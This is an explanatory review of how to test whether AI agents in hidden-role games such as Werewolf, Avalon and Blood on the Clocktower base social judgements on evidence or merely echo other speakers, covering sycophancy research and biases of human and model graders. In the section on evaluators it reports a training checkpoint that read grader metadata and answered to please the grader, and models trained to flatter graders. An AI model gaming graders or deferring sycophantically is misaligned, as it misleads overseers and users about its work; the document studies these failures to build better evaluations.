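# Testing Whether AI Agents Judge Others on Evidence or Imitate Conversation

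## What the evaluation must tell apart

AI agents now often work in groups, where they have to judge whether a report is true, whether a partner deserves trust, and who is working against the rest. An agent here is a language model that observes a setting, speaks and acts in it over several steps. A social judgement is its conclusion about another participant's role, honesty, knowledge or intentions. Agents can state such judgements fluently while copying the tone or accusations of earlier speakers, and an evaluator can rarely detect this from the transcript alone. Much of the research on the problem uses hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and Among Us, where players must infer who secretly belongs to the opposing team. The game software records every role and event, so an evaluator can look up the truth afterwards.

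*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game of this kind for six agents. Five are crew and one is an impostor, whose identity the crew don't know. Players move between the rooms of a map and see only what happens around them. The crew have tasks to finish, while the impostor kills crew members it meets. When someone reports a body, the survivors gather, speak in turn and vote on whom to eject.

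Suppose Alice reports Eve's body and tells the meeting, "I left Bob and Eve alone in Security. When I came back, Eve was dead." Carol, who spent the whole round in Navigation and met nobody, speaks next and says, "Yeah, it's Bob. Bob's been acting weird." Both vote for Bob, and Bob is the impostor. An evaluation that counts only correct votes would score Alice and Carol the same.

The evidence log, which records what happened and what each agent could observe, shows the difference between Alice's accusation and Carol's. Alice's claim is grounded, meaning that the speaker's own observations or actions support it. For Carol, Alice's words are testimony, another agent's account of what happened, which can be good evidence, weak evidence or a lie. Carol's reply looks like parroting, which is repeating an earlier accusation without new evidence, and nothing in the log supports "acting weird".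 But Carol may also have weighed Alice's account, found it convincing and expressed that conclusion badly.

That ambiguity affects a large share of accusations in real games. In 270 games between three frontier models, Yuan and colleagues classed 45.0% of accusations as directly observed, 43.4% as testimony-derived and 11.5% as strictly unsupported. "Testimony-derived" means only that the accuser had no first-hand basis and that another player had already named the same target in that meeting, so the class includes both careful trust and empty echoing. Some "strictly unsupported" accusations may also have had a basis. One agent admitted to having seen nobody and suspected Bob "based on route and timing", which could be a fair inference from what the others had said about their movements.

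*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) distinguishes social reading, which is inferring hidden roles from dialogue and private information, from social influence, which is changing how others vote. The question about Carol is about social reading. The evaluation should set social influence aside, because an agent could be excellent at changing votes and still be hopeless at working out who is lying.

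### Five sources of a judgement

Carol's vote could have come from several places, and so could any social judgement.

- Observed events are what the agent itself saw or did. Alice had these and Carol did not. Even Alice's observation falls short of proof, since another player could have walked into Security in the meantime.
- The content of testimony is what others say happened. Alice's account puts Bob alone with the victim shortly before the death, and that counts against Bob even for someone who was elsewhere.
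- Conversational style covers tone, fluency, confidence, slang and phrasing, apart from the facts a message conveys. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, describe how a model that judges a debate can echo the answer with the more polished or confident phrasing, even when it contains substantive errors.
- Pressure to agree grows with the number of players already on one side. Had Dave and Frank spoken against Bob too, Carol would have been the lone dissenter.
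- Prior expectations and plain guessing need no evidence from the round at all. With Eve dead, Carol has four suspects, so a blind pick names Bob one time in four. An agent can also bring a rule of thumb. The strategy notes that Yuan and colleagues gave the impostor include the line "reporters are always suspects", and a player with that habit would have gone for Alice.

### The two requirements

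Carol's vote is consistent with four of the five sources, and the transcript alone can't show which one it came from. The evaluator has to change the case and see how the vote responds. A judgement should change with the relevant evidence, but not with style alone.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older example of why such changes are necessary. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right, which looks identical to seeking the coin until somebody moves the coin.

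In conversation, the evaluator must choose carefully what to change. Suppose the evaluator rewrites the round so that Alice left Dave with Eve, and Alice now accuses Dave. Carol would switch to Dave whether she weighs evidence or repeats whatever the last speaker said, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two. A better test keeps the accusation but removes its support. Alice still names Bob, but now admits to having spent the round in the Cafeteria and seen nobody. If Carol weighs evidence, she should become much less sure, whereas if she echoes the last speaker, she will still vote for Bob. To test the effect of style, the evaluator keeps Alice's original facts but puts them into slang or halting sentences, which should not change Carol's vote.

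An agent can easily meet either requirement alone. One that always votes for Bob is stable under changes of style, and one that votes at random will often change its vote when the evidence changes. Evaluators therefore compare flip rates, the share of judgements that change between two versions of the same case. The flip rate should be high when decisive evidence differs, and the changes should be in the right direction. If only the wording differs, the rate should be close to that for exact repeats of the same case. Each comparison also needs a control condition, a run that holds everything fixed except the factor under test.

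Changing how a statement is worded sometimes changes the evidence it gives. "I think I saw Bob" is weaker evidence than "I saw Bob", so an agent that becomes less certain when it hears the hedge has responded correctly. A rewording counts as a change of style only if the facts and the speaker's stated certainty about them stay the same.

### When agreement is warranted

An evaluation should not count every case in which an agent adopts another's view as sycophancy, because it can be reasonable to believe testimony, meaning what others tell us. Philosophers have long disagreed about when it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the dispute with two cases. If a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won, it is clearly reasonable to believe them, but it is much less clearly reasonable to believe a stranger who tells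 you the same. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it. Their opponents reply that this would allow people to gullibly believe any anonymous blogger.

The camps disagree less about hidden-role games. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a nine-player Werewolf game in which players hold different private information and nothing guarantees that public statements are true. Every player knows that at least one speaker has a motive to lie, so even a non-reductionist should want Carol to weigh Alice's word before accepting it. Ignoring Alice would be just as bad, because most players are on the crew's side and have seen things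 that Carol has not. A speaker's role also doesn't settle whether a given statement is true. In the games of Yuan and colleagues, only 22.1% of the impostor's checkable claims were outright false, while the crew got 15.1% of their checkable claims about locations and sightings wrong.

Psychologists who study conformity in people distinguish informational influence, which is treating other people's views as evidence in order to be right, from normative influence, which is going along with others in order to be accepted. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to play an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. Each participant saw one symptom, which pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, and up to three diagnoses from human or AI colleagues, who were equally accurate and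 had independent information. If the symptom pointed to appendicitis and two colleagues said otherwise, it was rational to conform and side with the colleagues. The researchers counted as normative only the extra weight that a participant gave to one source over another of equal accuracy. On that measure, human and AI advisers had comparable informational influence in this first study, but AI advisers had less normative influence.

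The same idea defines deference between agents as moving towards another agent's view further than the evidence behind that view warrants. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots. A user's opinion is itself evidence, so some shift towards it may be rational. *BASIL* therefore looks for any additional shift when the opinion is the user's rather than an unnamed third party's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines sycophancy as agreement where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

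Independence matters as much as reliability. The physicians' colleagues each had separate information, so two of them provided more evidence than one, but Carol's view of Bob adds no evidence to Alice's. Dave would count one observation twice by treating Alice and Carol as two witnesses against Bob, and Frank may soon count it three times, though each step looks like reasonable trust in a majority.

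### Why language models are prone to the confusion

A language model first learns by predicting text, much of it written by people talking to each other. That text contains sound inferences about liars, but also pile-ons, confident bluffing and the habit of agreeing with the last speaker. A model can therefore write "Yeah, it's Bob" either because it has reasoned from evidence or because it is imitating these habits. Yao and colleagues list premature agreement, imitation of confident peers and borrowed phrasing among the tendencies that debating models can show without being told to.

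Training on human preferences can add to this. In the usual procedure people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version, in which the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to

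π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π_base is the model before this training, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the push. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. If answers that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it, then a sufficiently small push raises the rate of endorsement. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the original chance of endorsement, so a model that was already sure of the facts barely moves. Players in a hidden-role game are seldom sure of anything. If the habit carries over from users to fellow players, that is where one would expect to find it.

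The evidence that real preference data favour agreeable answers is weaker than many researchers assume. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 88.7% agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and how often it was the less agreeable one in three large datasets. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. Part of this margin came from cases where the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin ranged from +23.4 points in one dataset to −2.3 in another. A small average margin can still matter because optimisation amplifies it, but "people prefer flattery, so models flatter" is too simple an explanation. Context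 also contributes. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

### Users, peers and evaluators

Sycophancy is deference or flattery that seeks approval or agreement at the expense of accuracy. "Seeks" describes a pattern of behaviour and does not imply an inner motive. An agent can direct sycophancy at three parties.

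Most research on sycophancy concerns the user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from agreement with stated facts to excessive protection of a user's self-image. On posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the eight models tested sided with the poster in 42% of cases where the crowd had found the poster at fault. In the game, the user would be the person running it, who remarks that Bob looks guilty.

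Carol may be sycophantic toward a peer. According to *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), researchers studied sycophancy between models and users before they studied it between agents. Yao and colleagues define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned job. For instance, a debater might give up a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one. Distinguishing this from justified trust requires dedicated controls.

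The evaluator is the easiest target to overlook. Højmark and colleagues asked one OpenAI training checkpoint for a random odd number. The model could also see a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4. An agent like that could learn that graders reward talk of alibis and sightlines, and produce such talk regardless of what its vote depended on. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of a model to be sycophantic to the user, to the grader or to company leadership. On a set of short coding tasks, each version favoured its own target, so a good result on one kind of sycophancy is poor evidence about the others.

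"Sycophancy-free" describes an aim, and no established standard defines it. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition. Their experts disagreed so much about which behaviours qualify that the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. Two existing benchmarks place Gemini at opposite ends of their rankings, because one tests whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals and the other looks at validation and framing in personal advice. An evaluator can aim for something narrower, a score that an agent can't raise simply by agreeing. If a confident peer is right on half of a set of two-way choices, an agent that always agrees with it scores 50%, and so does one that always objects.

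### Behaviour and understanding

Both requirements concern what a judgement depends on. An agent could meet them, and the question of whether it "really" understands other minds would remain open.

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two criteria for a valid test of it. The task must require the test-taker to distinguish another's mental state from its own knowledge, and the tester must rule out simpler ways of reaching the answer, such as keyword matching. Changing evidence and style separately helps rule them out, but it does not reveal what happens inside the model when the answer is right.

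*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the internal computation behind a model's answers. In the task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the subject must say where Sally will look. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. They traced how it reached its answer by swapping the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. One group of heads tracked whether a representation no longer matched the current state of the world. Largely the same heads did this for Sally's belief, an outdated photograph and a copied variable in Python code. Adding a signal taken from photograph problems shifted answers about beliefs at least as strongly as adding one taken from belief problems. The model's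 success therefore depends partly on mechanisms that are not specific to minds, though the experiments don't rule out belief-specific computation as well.

The behavioural question is more urgent for someone deciding whether to act on Carol's accusation. If Carol's vote depends on the evidence and not on the slang, it is useful whichever heads produced it. Atwell and colleagues likewise use "belief" to mean the probabilities a model states when asked. They treat these probabilities as behavioural commitments and assume nothing about an inner state behind them.

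## Why win rates and ratings of conversation are not enough

Most evaluations of agents in social games count wins. Others ask a person or a second language model to rate the agent's social skill from the transcript. Yuan and colleagues built their game partly because outcome scores make it hard to tell whether what an agent says is based on anything it saw. Alice and Carol would win or lose together, and a rater could easily prefer Carol if she were more likeable.

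### Winning without judging well

Players can win a game by trusting someone blindly. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill a villager each night. Everyone votes each day on whom to exile, and one villager, the Seer, learns another player's role every night. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) simulated 100,000 games in which nobody shared information, and the villagers won 1.2% of them. When the Seer announced every werewolf it found and the others believed it without question, the villagers won every time. The simulation leaves out that werewolves can falsely claim to be the Seer. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the win rates would wrongly conclude that the villagers who trusted most blindly were the best at working out who the werewolves were.

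Saying little can also help a werewolf. In ten games between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round and Gemini's spoke 1.75 times. Bailis and colleagues think the extra talk probably gave Gemini's villagers more chances to catch GPT-4's werewolves, and other players sometimes found GPT-4's messages suspicious just because they were long. Ten games can't establish much, but the explanation is plausible. A quiet werewolf gives other players less to check, so it can survive without working out what any of them believe.

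Fu, in *Who's the Impostor?*, studied influence and detection on a much larger scale. In each game, three agents receive the same secret word and a fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The agents describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Across 90,720 games with nine models, an agent's influence correlated strongly with how central it was in the network of votes (r about 0.87). An agent might become central by being right early or by having peers who tend to follow others. Because the network is built from votes, part of the correlation may also result from how the measures are calculated.

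The link between detecting impostors and winning was weaker, with r about 0.61 and p = 0.17. If detection and winning were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about one time in six. The large number of games doesn't make the correlation much more certain, because it was calculated across only nine models. Fu's data are compatible with either a fairly strong link or no link.

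Fu also randomised speaking order. Speaking in the middle or late reduced the impostor's chances by 1.11 percentage points, a small effect compared with the differences between models, whose win rates as impostor ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%. Agents with information about teams did worse than agents without it. An evaluator who judged by results would conclude that the extra information made them worse at reading others, but they may only have coordinated badly.

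Win rates also depend on luck and the rules of the game. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) point out in *MafiaScope* that an agent that votes correctly may be guessing. Some games also favour one side regardless of who plays. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) tested ten models on 22 games, six of them with hidden roles. They rated each side separately and measured how far the rules favoured a side when every player moved at random. GPT-5-mini was the best model at playing the loyal side in Resistance, a game about sabotaged missions, but ranked in the middle as a saboteur. A single rating for the game would have averaged these two results. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, came first in Insider, another hidden-role game, although the smallest models did not reliably beat chance at voting for hidden opponents in most such games.

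A game with movement and chores can reward skills that have nothing to do with other players. In *SocialGrid* (2026), models differed in how well they carried out tasks, but their trust ratings and votes stayed near chance regardless of model size. The paper could show this because it gave the agents full help with planning and scored trust separately.

### What the Clocktower ranking mixes together

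In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) tested much stronger models on Blood on the Clocktower, a Werewolf-like game in which every role has a special power. The good players try to execute the Demon, who kills one player each night. The evil players know one another from the start. Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games, each with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team.

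GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came top. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Elo formula converts that gap into an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 0.92,

so Astra should win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. That is fast progress at something. The transcripts, which include private messages and reasoning, give a better idea of what.

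In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. An evil teammate, whose power didn't depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power to confirm that he had been evil, so they believed the Demon's claim. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

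A win rate counts this game only as a loss for the good team. But the good players did base their trust on evidence, because a check had confirmed a claim. Their mistake was to overestimate how strong that evidence was. A Demon knows who the evil players are and can correctly accuse one at any time. The confirmation therefore favours "Investigator" only to the extent that a real Investigator was more likely to make that accusation than a Demon willing to sacrifice a teammate. An agent that ignored the confirmation would have done better in this game but would be a worse judge in general.

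In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon. One evil player would inherit the Demon's role if he was executed, so she joined the calls for his execution. She added that if the game continued, the table should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint, a good role whose execution makes evil win. The Saint agreed. Anyone counting correct votes would credit the good players for an execution that the evil player wanted.

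Bluffing, deduction, memory and coordination between copies could all contribute to a 430-point gap, and the ranking can't separate their effects. Writing style could also affect the results. Every evil player runs on one model and every good player on another, so a good player might find the evil team by noticing who writes differently. Bailis and colleagues set one model against another in the same way and remark that both models seemed adept at noticing the difference in style and identifying the other team. Patel's ranking doesn't show whether the Clocktower players did so. Mixing models within each team would weaken the cue, and so would passing every message through the same rewriting model.

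### The case for outcomes

An agent may charm its opponents, but the game engine still determines the winner by a fixed procedure, so nobody has to decide whether a remark was insightful. This makes game outcomes attractive for training, where a model will exploit any weakness in the grader.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested how much a small model, Qwen3-4B, could learn from social games. The model first imitated the winning side's turns from 292 games played by three stronger models. It then played one seat in new games, with frozen copies of itself as teammates, against a team run by the larger Gemma-3-27B. The researchers replayed each starting position eight times and trained the model to favor the choices from the more successful replays, without having a judge read the conversation.

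On the three training games (Werewolves, Undercover and Insider), the win rate against Gemma rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after learning from outcomes. On three held-out games (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon), imitation raised the rate only from 39% to 40%, but learning from outcomes raised it to 54%. With a strategy guide written by GPT-5, the rate was only 42% on the training games and 43% on the held-out games.

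The 54% is flattering because the researchers reported the main run at its best point on the held-out games. With further training it fell to 45%, while the win rate on the training games rose to 86%. A repeat run reached 51% early on, then dropped to 38%. Ten runs with less compute, each scored at a fixed end point, averaged 46%. The transfer looks real, but a gain of six points over imitation is a more cautious estimate than fifteen.

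Transfer to other games rules out the possibility that the model merely memorised three games, but it does not show that votes depend on evidence. Useful habits also transfer, such as saying what you know early and voting as a block. In Werewolves, trained Seers announced their findings 63% of the time, up from 35%, and unanimous villager votes rose from 35% to 64% of rounds. Across the six games, near-verbatim copying of earlier speeches rose from 19% to 43% of speeches.

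In one game, the Seer reported that Donald was a villager and added that Kathleen and Laura looked suspicious because they were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers copied the accusation word for word, even Shirley, who therefore referred to herself in the third person. All four voted for Kathleen, who was a werewolf, and the village won.

The villagers were parroting the Seer, and the training rewarded it. The reward was not mistaken, because following an honest Seer is also good play. But an evaluator can't tell from the win whether these villagers would have copied a werewolf's speech just as readily. In a game of Chameleon, the trained model played the hidden side and copied a citizen's accusation against an innocent player, and the whole table voted for that player.

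Other results suggest that the model also got better at finding hidden players. On the held-out games, its majority-side votes landed on a hidden player 64% of the time, up from 47% after imitation. The majority side's overall win rate also rose from 41% to 57% against Qwen3.8-27B, a model absent from training, so it had learned more than Gemma's habits. The hidden side's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, so its improvement did not carry over to the new opponent. Changing the opponent is easy, and here it revealed a weakness that the headline win rate did not show.

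Researchers disagree somewhat about how much agents learn from win-loss rewards alone. He and colleagues cite *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* for the finding that such rewards don't reliably teach social deduction. That paper's training method rewards social reading and influence directly, and the win rate serves as an outside check. The trained agent won 96% of its games against Qwen3-4B without predicting hidden roles nearly perfectly. Its F1 score for those predictions, which penalises both missed wolves and false accusations, was below 0.75 in those games.

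### What human raters respond to

A rater can look past the result and consider what the agent said, but how the agent said it can strongly influence the rater's judgment. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then pick the person. Every language model had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. In one condition, the instructions also described the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

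Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time without the persona and 73% of the time with it. For LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 38% and 56%. Chance is 50%, so interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than they picked the actual humans. The underlying model was the same in both conditions, so GPT-4.5's 37-point increase came from a description of how to behave.

The interrogators' own explanations fit this. Their reasons most often concerned linguistic style (27%), followed by the flow of the interaction (23%). Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. People don't always know why they made a choice, but the difference between the two conditions doesn't depend on their explanations. Even in a longer, 15-minute version, people picked GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%.

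The study is a warning about rating social judgement, but only by analogy. The interrogators had to decide who was human, and slang is fair evidence for that. Nobody asked them whether a witness had understood another person correctly. Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain a pass, because the model has to seem more human than a real person in the other window. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won because they made mistakes as a person would. Someone rating agents for "social intelligence" sees the same kinds of typos and jokes, and has little else to go on without the log.

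Raters may also reward warmth and agreement. An agent that tells each speaker "good point" and then repeats the point is pleasant to read, whether or not it has judged anyone correctly.

### What model judges respond to

Replacing human raters with a language model saves money but introduces biases that are, if anything, more regular than those of people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews many of these biases. Model judges favour longer answers and those in a particular position. Some also show a bandwagon effect, which is a serious defect in a grader meant to detect whether agents follow the crowd. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models.

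*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for assertiveness bias, a preference for confident answers over hedged ones. In a hidden-role game, a judge with this bias would rate the better player lower. If Carol had said "Probably Bob, but I'm only going by Alice's account", she would have described her evidence exactly. The judge would prefer "It's Bob" because it sounds more decisive, even though it conveys less information.

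*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how people and models rated the verbosity of the same responses. Model ratings closely tracked length (r = 0.87), while human ratings did so much less (r = 0.44). People seem to distinguish a long answer from a wordy one. More worryingly, the model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with what that model said about itself, in a way that human ratings did not. An agent could therefore be rated as careful and perceptive because it describes itself that way.

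Model judges do especially poorly on social material. *SocialArena* (2026) asked four models to assign one of four preference labels to items that human experts had already labelled. The models matched the experts' labels 43% to 45% of the time, while individual people matched them 84% of the time. The models' written critiques were consistent with the experts' only 16% to 25% of the time, compared with 76% for people, so even a correct label often came with the wrong reason. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of intentionality and style had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings. That comparison used 50 samples, so the true correlations could be much higher or lower, but Opus was the strongest judge tried, and its instructions had been extensively refined.

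Many earlier studies relied on the judge from SOTOPIA, a 2024 framework that scores role-played conversations on seven social dimensions. He, Zhou and Sap found that the judge's scores agreed with game outcomes in 92.5% of comparisons between players. This agreement supports the judge less than it seems to, because the transcript of a finished game usually reveals who won, and the judge could have based its scores on the result.

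Still, a rating sometimes reveals a problem that a win rate misses. When He and colleagues applied the SOTOPIA rubric to their trained model, the judge's explanations of its believability marks cited copying for 28% of players before reinforcement learning and 63% at the peak. The average believability mark fell from 6.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Marks for achieving goals went up, so averaging the dimensions would have hidden the drop in believability, which was the only useful signal.

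### Did tone selection help Revac?

Style matters to agent builders as well as to graders. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that won the open division of a Mafia competition at the NeurIPS conference. An early version analysed the game in one stage and spoke or voted in another. The developers then added a memory of each player's claims and alliances. The final version, Revac_8, also has a tone selector, which sets the agent's tone to aggressive, withdrawn, logical or sceptical. Arya and colleagues call the selector "arguably" their most critical innovation.

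Their evidence doesn't isolate it. They tested successive versions on 13 cases and gave each version two scores between 0 and 1, the share of roles the agent identified correctly and a model judge's mark for its reasoning. The last comparison, between the version with memory and the one that also selects a tone, is the closest to an ablation.

| Model running the agent | Roles correct, without tone selector | Roles correct, with it | Judged reasoning, without tone selector | Judged reasoning, with it |
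|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low effort) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Only GPT-5-mini improved, and that gain is hard to attribute to tone because the selector runs after the agent has analysed who holds which role. Noise in the 13 cases or some other change between versions is a more likely explanation. Neither score measures persuasion, which the selector is meant to improve. The evidence for the selector consists of selected examples and the tournament, which Revac_8 won with a rating of 13.9 against 7.8 for the runner-up. Because the memory and all other components were also switched on, the tournament result doesn't isolate the selector's effect.

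The results also give reason for caution about the judge. The first version of Revac, running on GPT-5-mini, identified the fewest roles of all nine combinations of version and model (0.62) but received the highest mark for reasoning (0.71). Across the nine, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.1. Sound reasoning may often have led to wrong answers on these hard cases, or the judge may have favored well-written explanations. Arya and colleagues averaged the two scores equally, so readers can't tell from the final score which of these happened.

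A proper test would fix the agent's private analysis and intended vote, and then have it speak with the selector on in half of the games and off in the other half. If other players followed the agent more often with the selector on, that would show that its tone persuaded them, but it would not be evidence that the agent's own judgement was good.

### Making graders harder to impress

The first remedy is to limit what the grader sees. The evaluator should remove the model's name, because *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges tend to favour their own outputs. The evaluator should also replace player names with neutral labels and hide who won. He and colleagues did some of this when they had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label speeches. They gave it each player's role and private information, but not the game's result or how much training the speaker had received.

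Even when names are hidden, a grader can recognise its own phrasing or favour a speech for its humour. The evaluator can avoid this by extracting the factual claims from each speech and having the grader score those. Alice's speech becomes "Alice left Bob and Eve alone in Security; Eve was dead when Alice returned." Carol's becomes "Bob is the impostor; Bob has acted weirdly", with no event attached to either claim. Without her easy manner, little of Carol's case remains. The extraction should keep any hedges, because they are part of the content.

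Labels extracted from speeches need checking too. He et al. required a supporting quotation for every label and discarded the 68 of 19,798 whose quotation did not appear in the speech. They then checked 40 labels by hand. All 16 labels for framing an innocent player or telling a white lie were right, as were seven of the eight for echoing others. Only about six in eight were right for citing evidence and for reasoning about other minds, the categories that matter most for grounded judgement.

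To measure how much style still affects the verdict, the evaluator can show the judge a plain and a chatty version of the same speech, with identical facts and the same stated certainty. *MM-JudgeBias* did this for length, pairing responses with wordier versions of the same meaning, and some judges strongly preferred the wordy ones. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice with the order swapped, and calling it a tie or sending it to a person if the verdict flips. It also suggests cutting the longer answer to at most 20% more than the length of the shorter one, but that is risky here because the cut may remove the only sentence about where the speaker was standing. Rewriting both speeches to a similar length is safer.

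Finally, the judge should pass a test before it grades anything. *SIT-Eval* (2026), which concerns AI tutors, calibrates its judge on "golden" dialogues whose correct verdicts are known. Hidden-role games make such cases easy to produce because the correct answers are recorded in the game log. The test set must include eloquent but unfounded speeches and clumsy but well-founded ones. If the polished speaker is always right in the test cases, a judge that rewards polish will pass.

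Adding more judges is a poor substitute for this. A panel averages out its members' individual quirks but, according to the psychometric comparison of 25 models, not the biases they share. Five judges that all like confident speakers will agree about Carol and so appear reliable.

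## Building a game with known evidence

To score Carol's vote against the evidence, the evaluator needs a complete record of it. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* describes a format that covers One Night Werewolf, classic Werewolf and Avalon. At each step, the software stores every player's hidden role, the public state of the game, what the player wrote, and the action it extracted from that text, such as a vote or an accusation. It also tracks each player's private observations.

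Without the private observations, the evaluator couldn't distinguish Carol's vote from Alice's. The log should contain the exact text each agent received, because a summary written afterwards may add something the agent never saw. The evaluator should also shuffle names, seats and speaking order between games, so that none of them gives away a role.

### Conversational and spatial games

Avalon is almost purely conversational. Players send small teams on quests, and each team member secretly plays a success or fail card. Good wins after three successful quests and evil after three failed ones. If a team of three produces two fail cards, every player knows that at least two of its members are evil. Apart from such results, players can judge each other only by votes and conversation. The game has no locations, so players can't have alibis. When a player says "I am Percival", the evaluator can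 look up the truth, but no other player has witnessed anything that would prove or disprove the claim.

These games are good for testing whether an agent reasons about motives and voting patterns. They are much less useful for testing whether it distinguishes what it saw from what it heard, because most players see the same public events.

In a spatial game such as Among Us, every player has a different partial view. If a player says "I was in Electrical with Dave," Dave knows whether that is true, and the evaluator can check it against the log. Mirakhor (2026) built a benchmark of this kind, which measures grounding among other abilities, and ran more than 8,700 games with 21 model families. However, agents also have to navigate, and those that do it poorly see little and so have little evidence to reason from. Players also tend to spend meetings discussing where everyone was, which leaves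 less room for the slow inferences about loyalty that Avalon requires.

A useful compromise is to script the movement. The evaluator writes down what each player saw, gives that text to the agent, and starts the game at the meeting, so every model gets the same evidence. But the agent can't look for more evidence, so a scripted game doesn't test how well it decides whom to follow.

### A worked example

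In this invented round, the impostor has killed one of the seven players, and A, B, C, D, E and F remain. A is a crew member and begins with no reason to suspect anyone in particular, so each of the other five has a 1/5 probability of being the impostor.

A was with B at the time of the kill, which clears B and leaves 1/4 each for C, D, E and F. A then sees C near the body. Suppose that this sighting is four times as likely if C is the impostor as if C is innocent. A should multiply C's probability by four, leave the others alone, and rescale so that the total is 1:

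P(C) = (4 × 1/4) / (4 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4) = 4/7.

Finally, D gives a fluent, confident speech accusing E but mentions nothing D saw. If such a speech is equally likely from either team and whoever the impostor is, updating on it multiplies every probability by the same number, which rescaling cancels out.

| What A learns | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
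| B was with A during the kill | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C was near the body | 0 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| D accuses E | 0 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

If A now votes for E, the evidence can't explain it. A vote for C is right even when C turns out to be innocent, which should happen in three of every seven rounds.

The answer depends on the two assumptions. If the sighting were only twice as likely when C is guilty, C's probability would be 2/5. C would still be the main suspect, so a score based on who ranks first is safer than one based on the exact fraction. The assumption about D is harder to justify, because crew members may accuse guilty players more often than innocent ones, even when they don't explain why. If D were twice as likely to accuse E when E is the impostor, E should rise to 1/4 and C should fall to 1/2. The evaluator can estimate both ratios by counting how often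 such sightings and accusations happen in a large set of logged games, or can avoid the problem with D by having a script generate the accusation at random.

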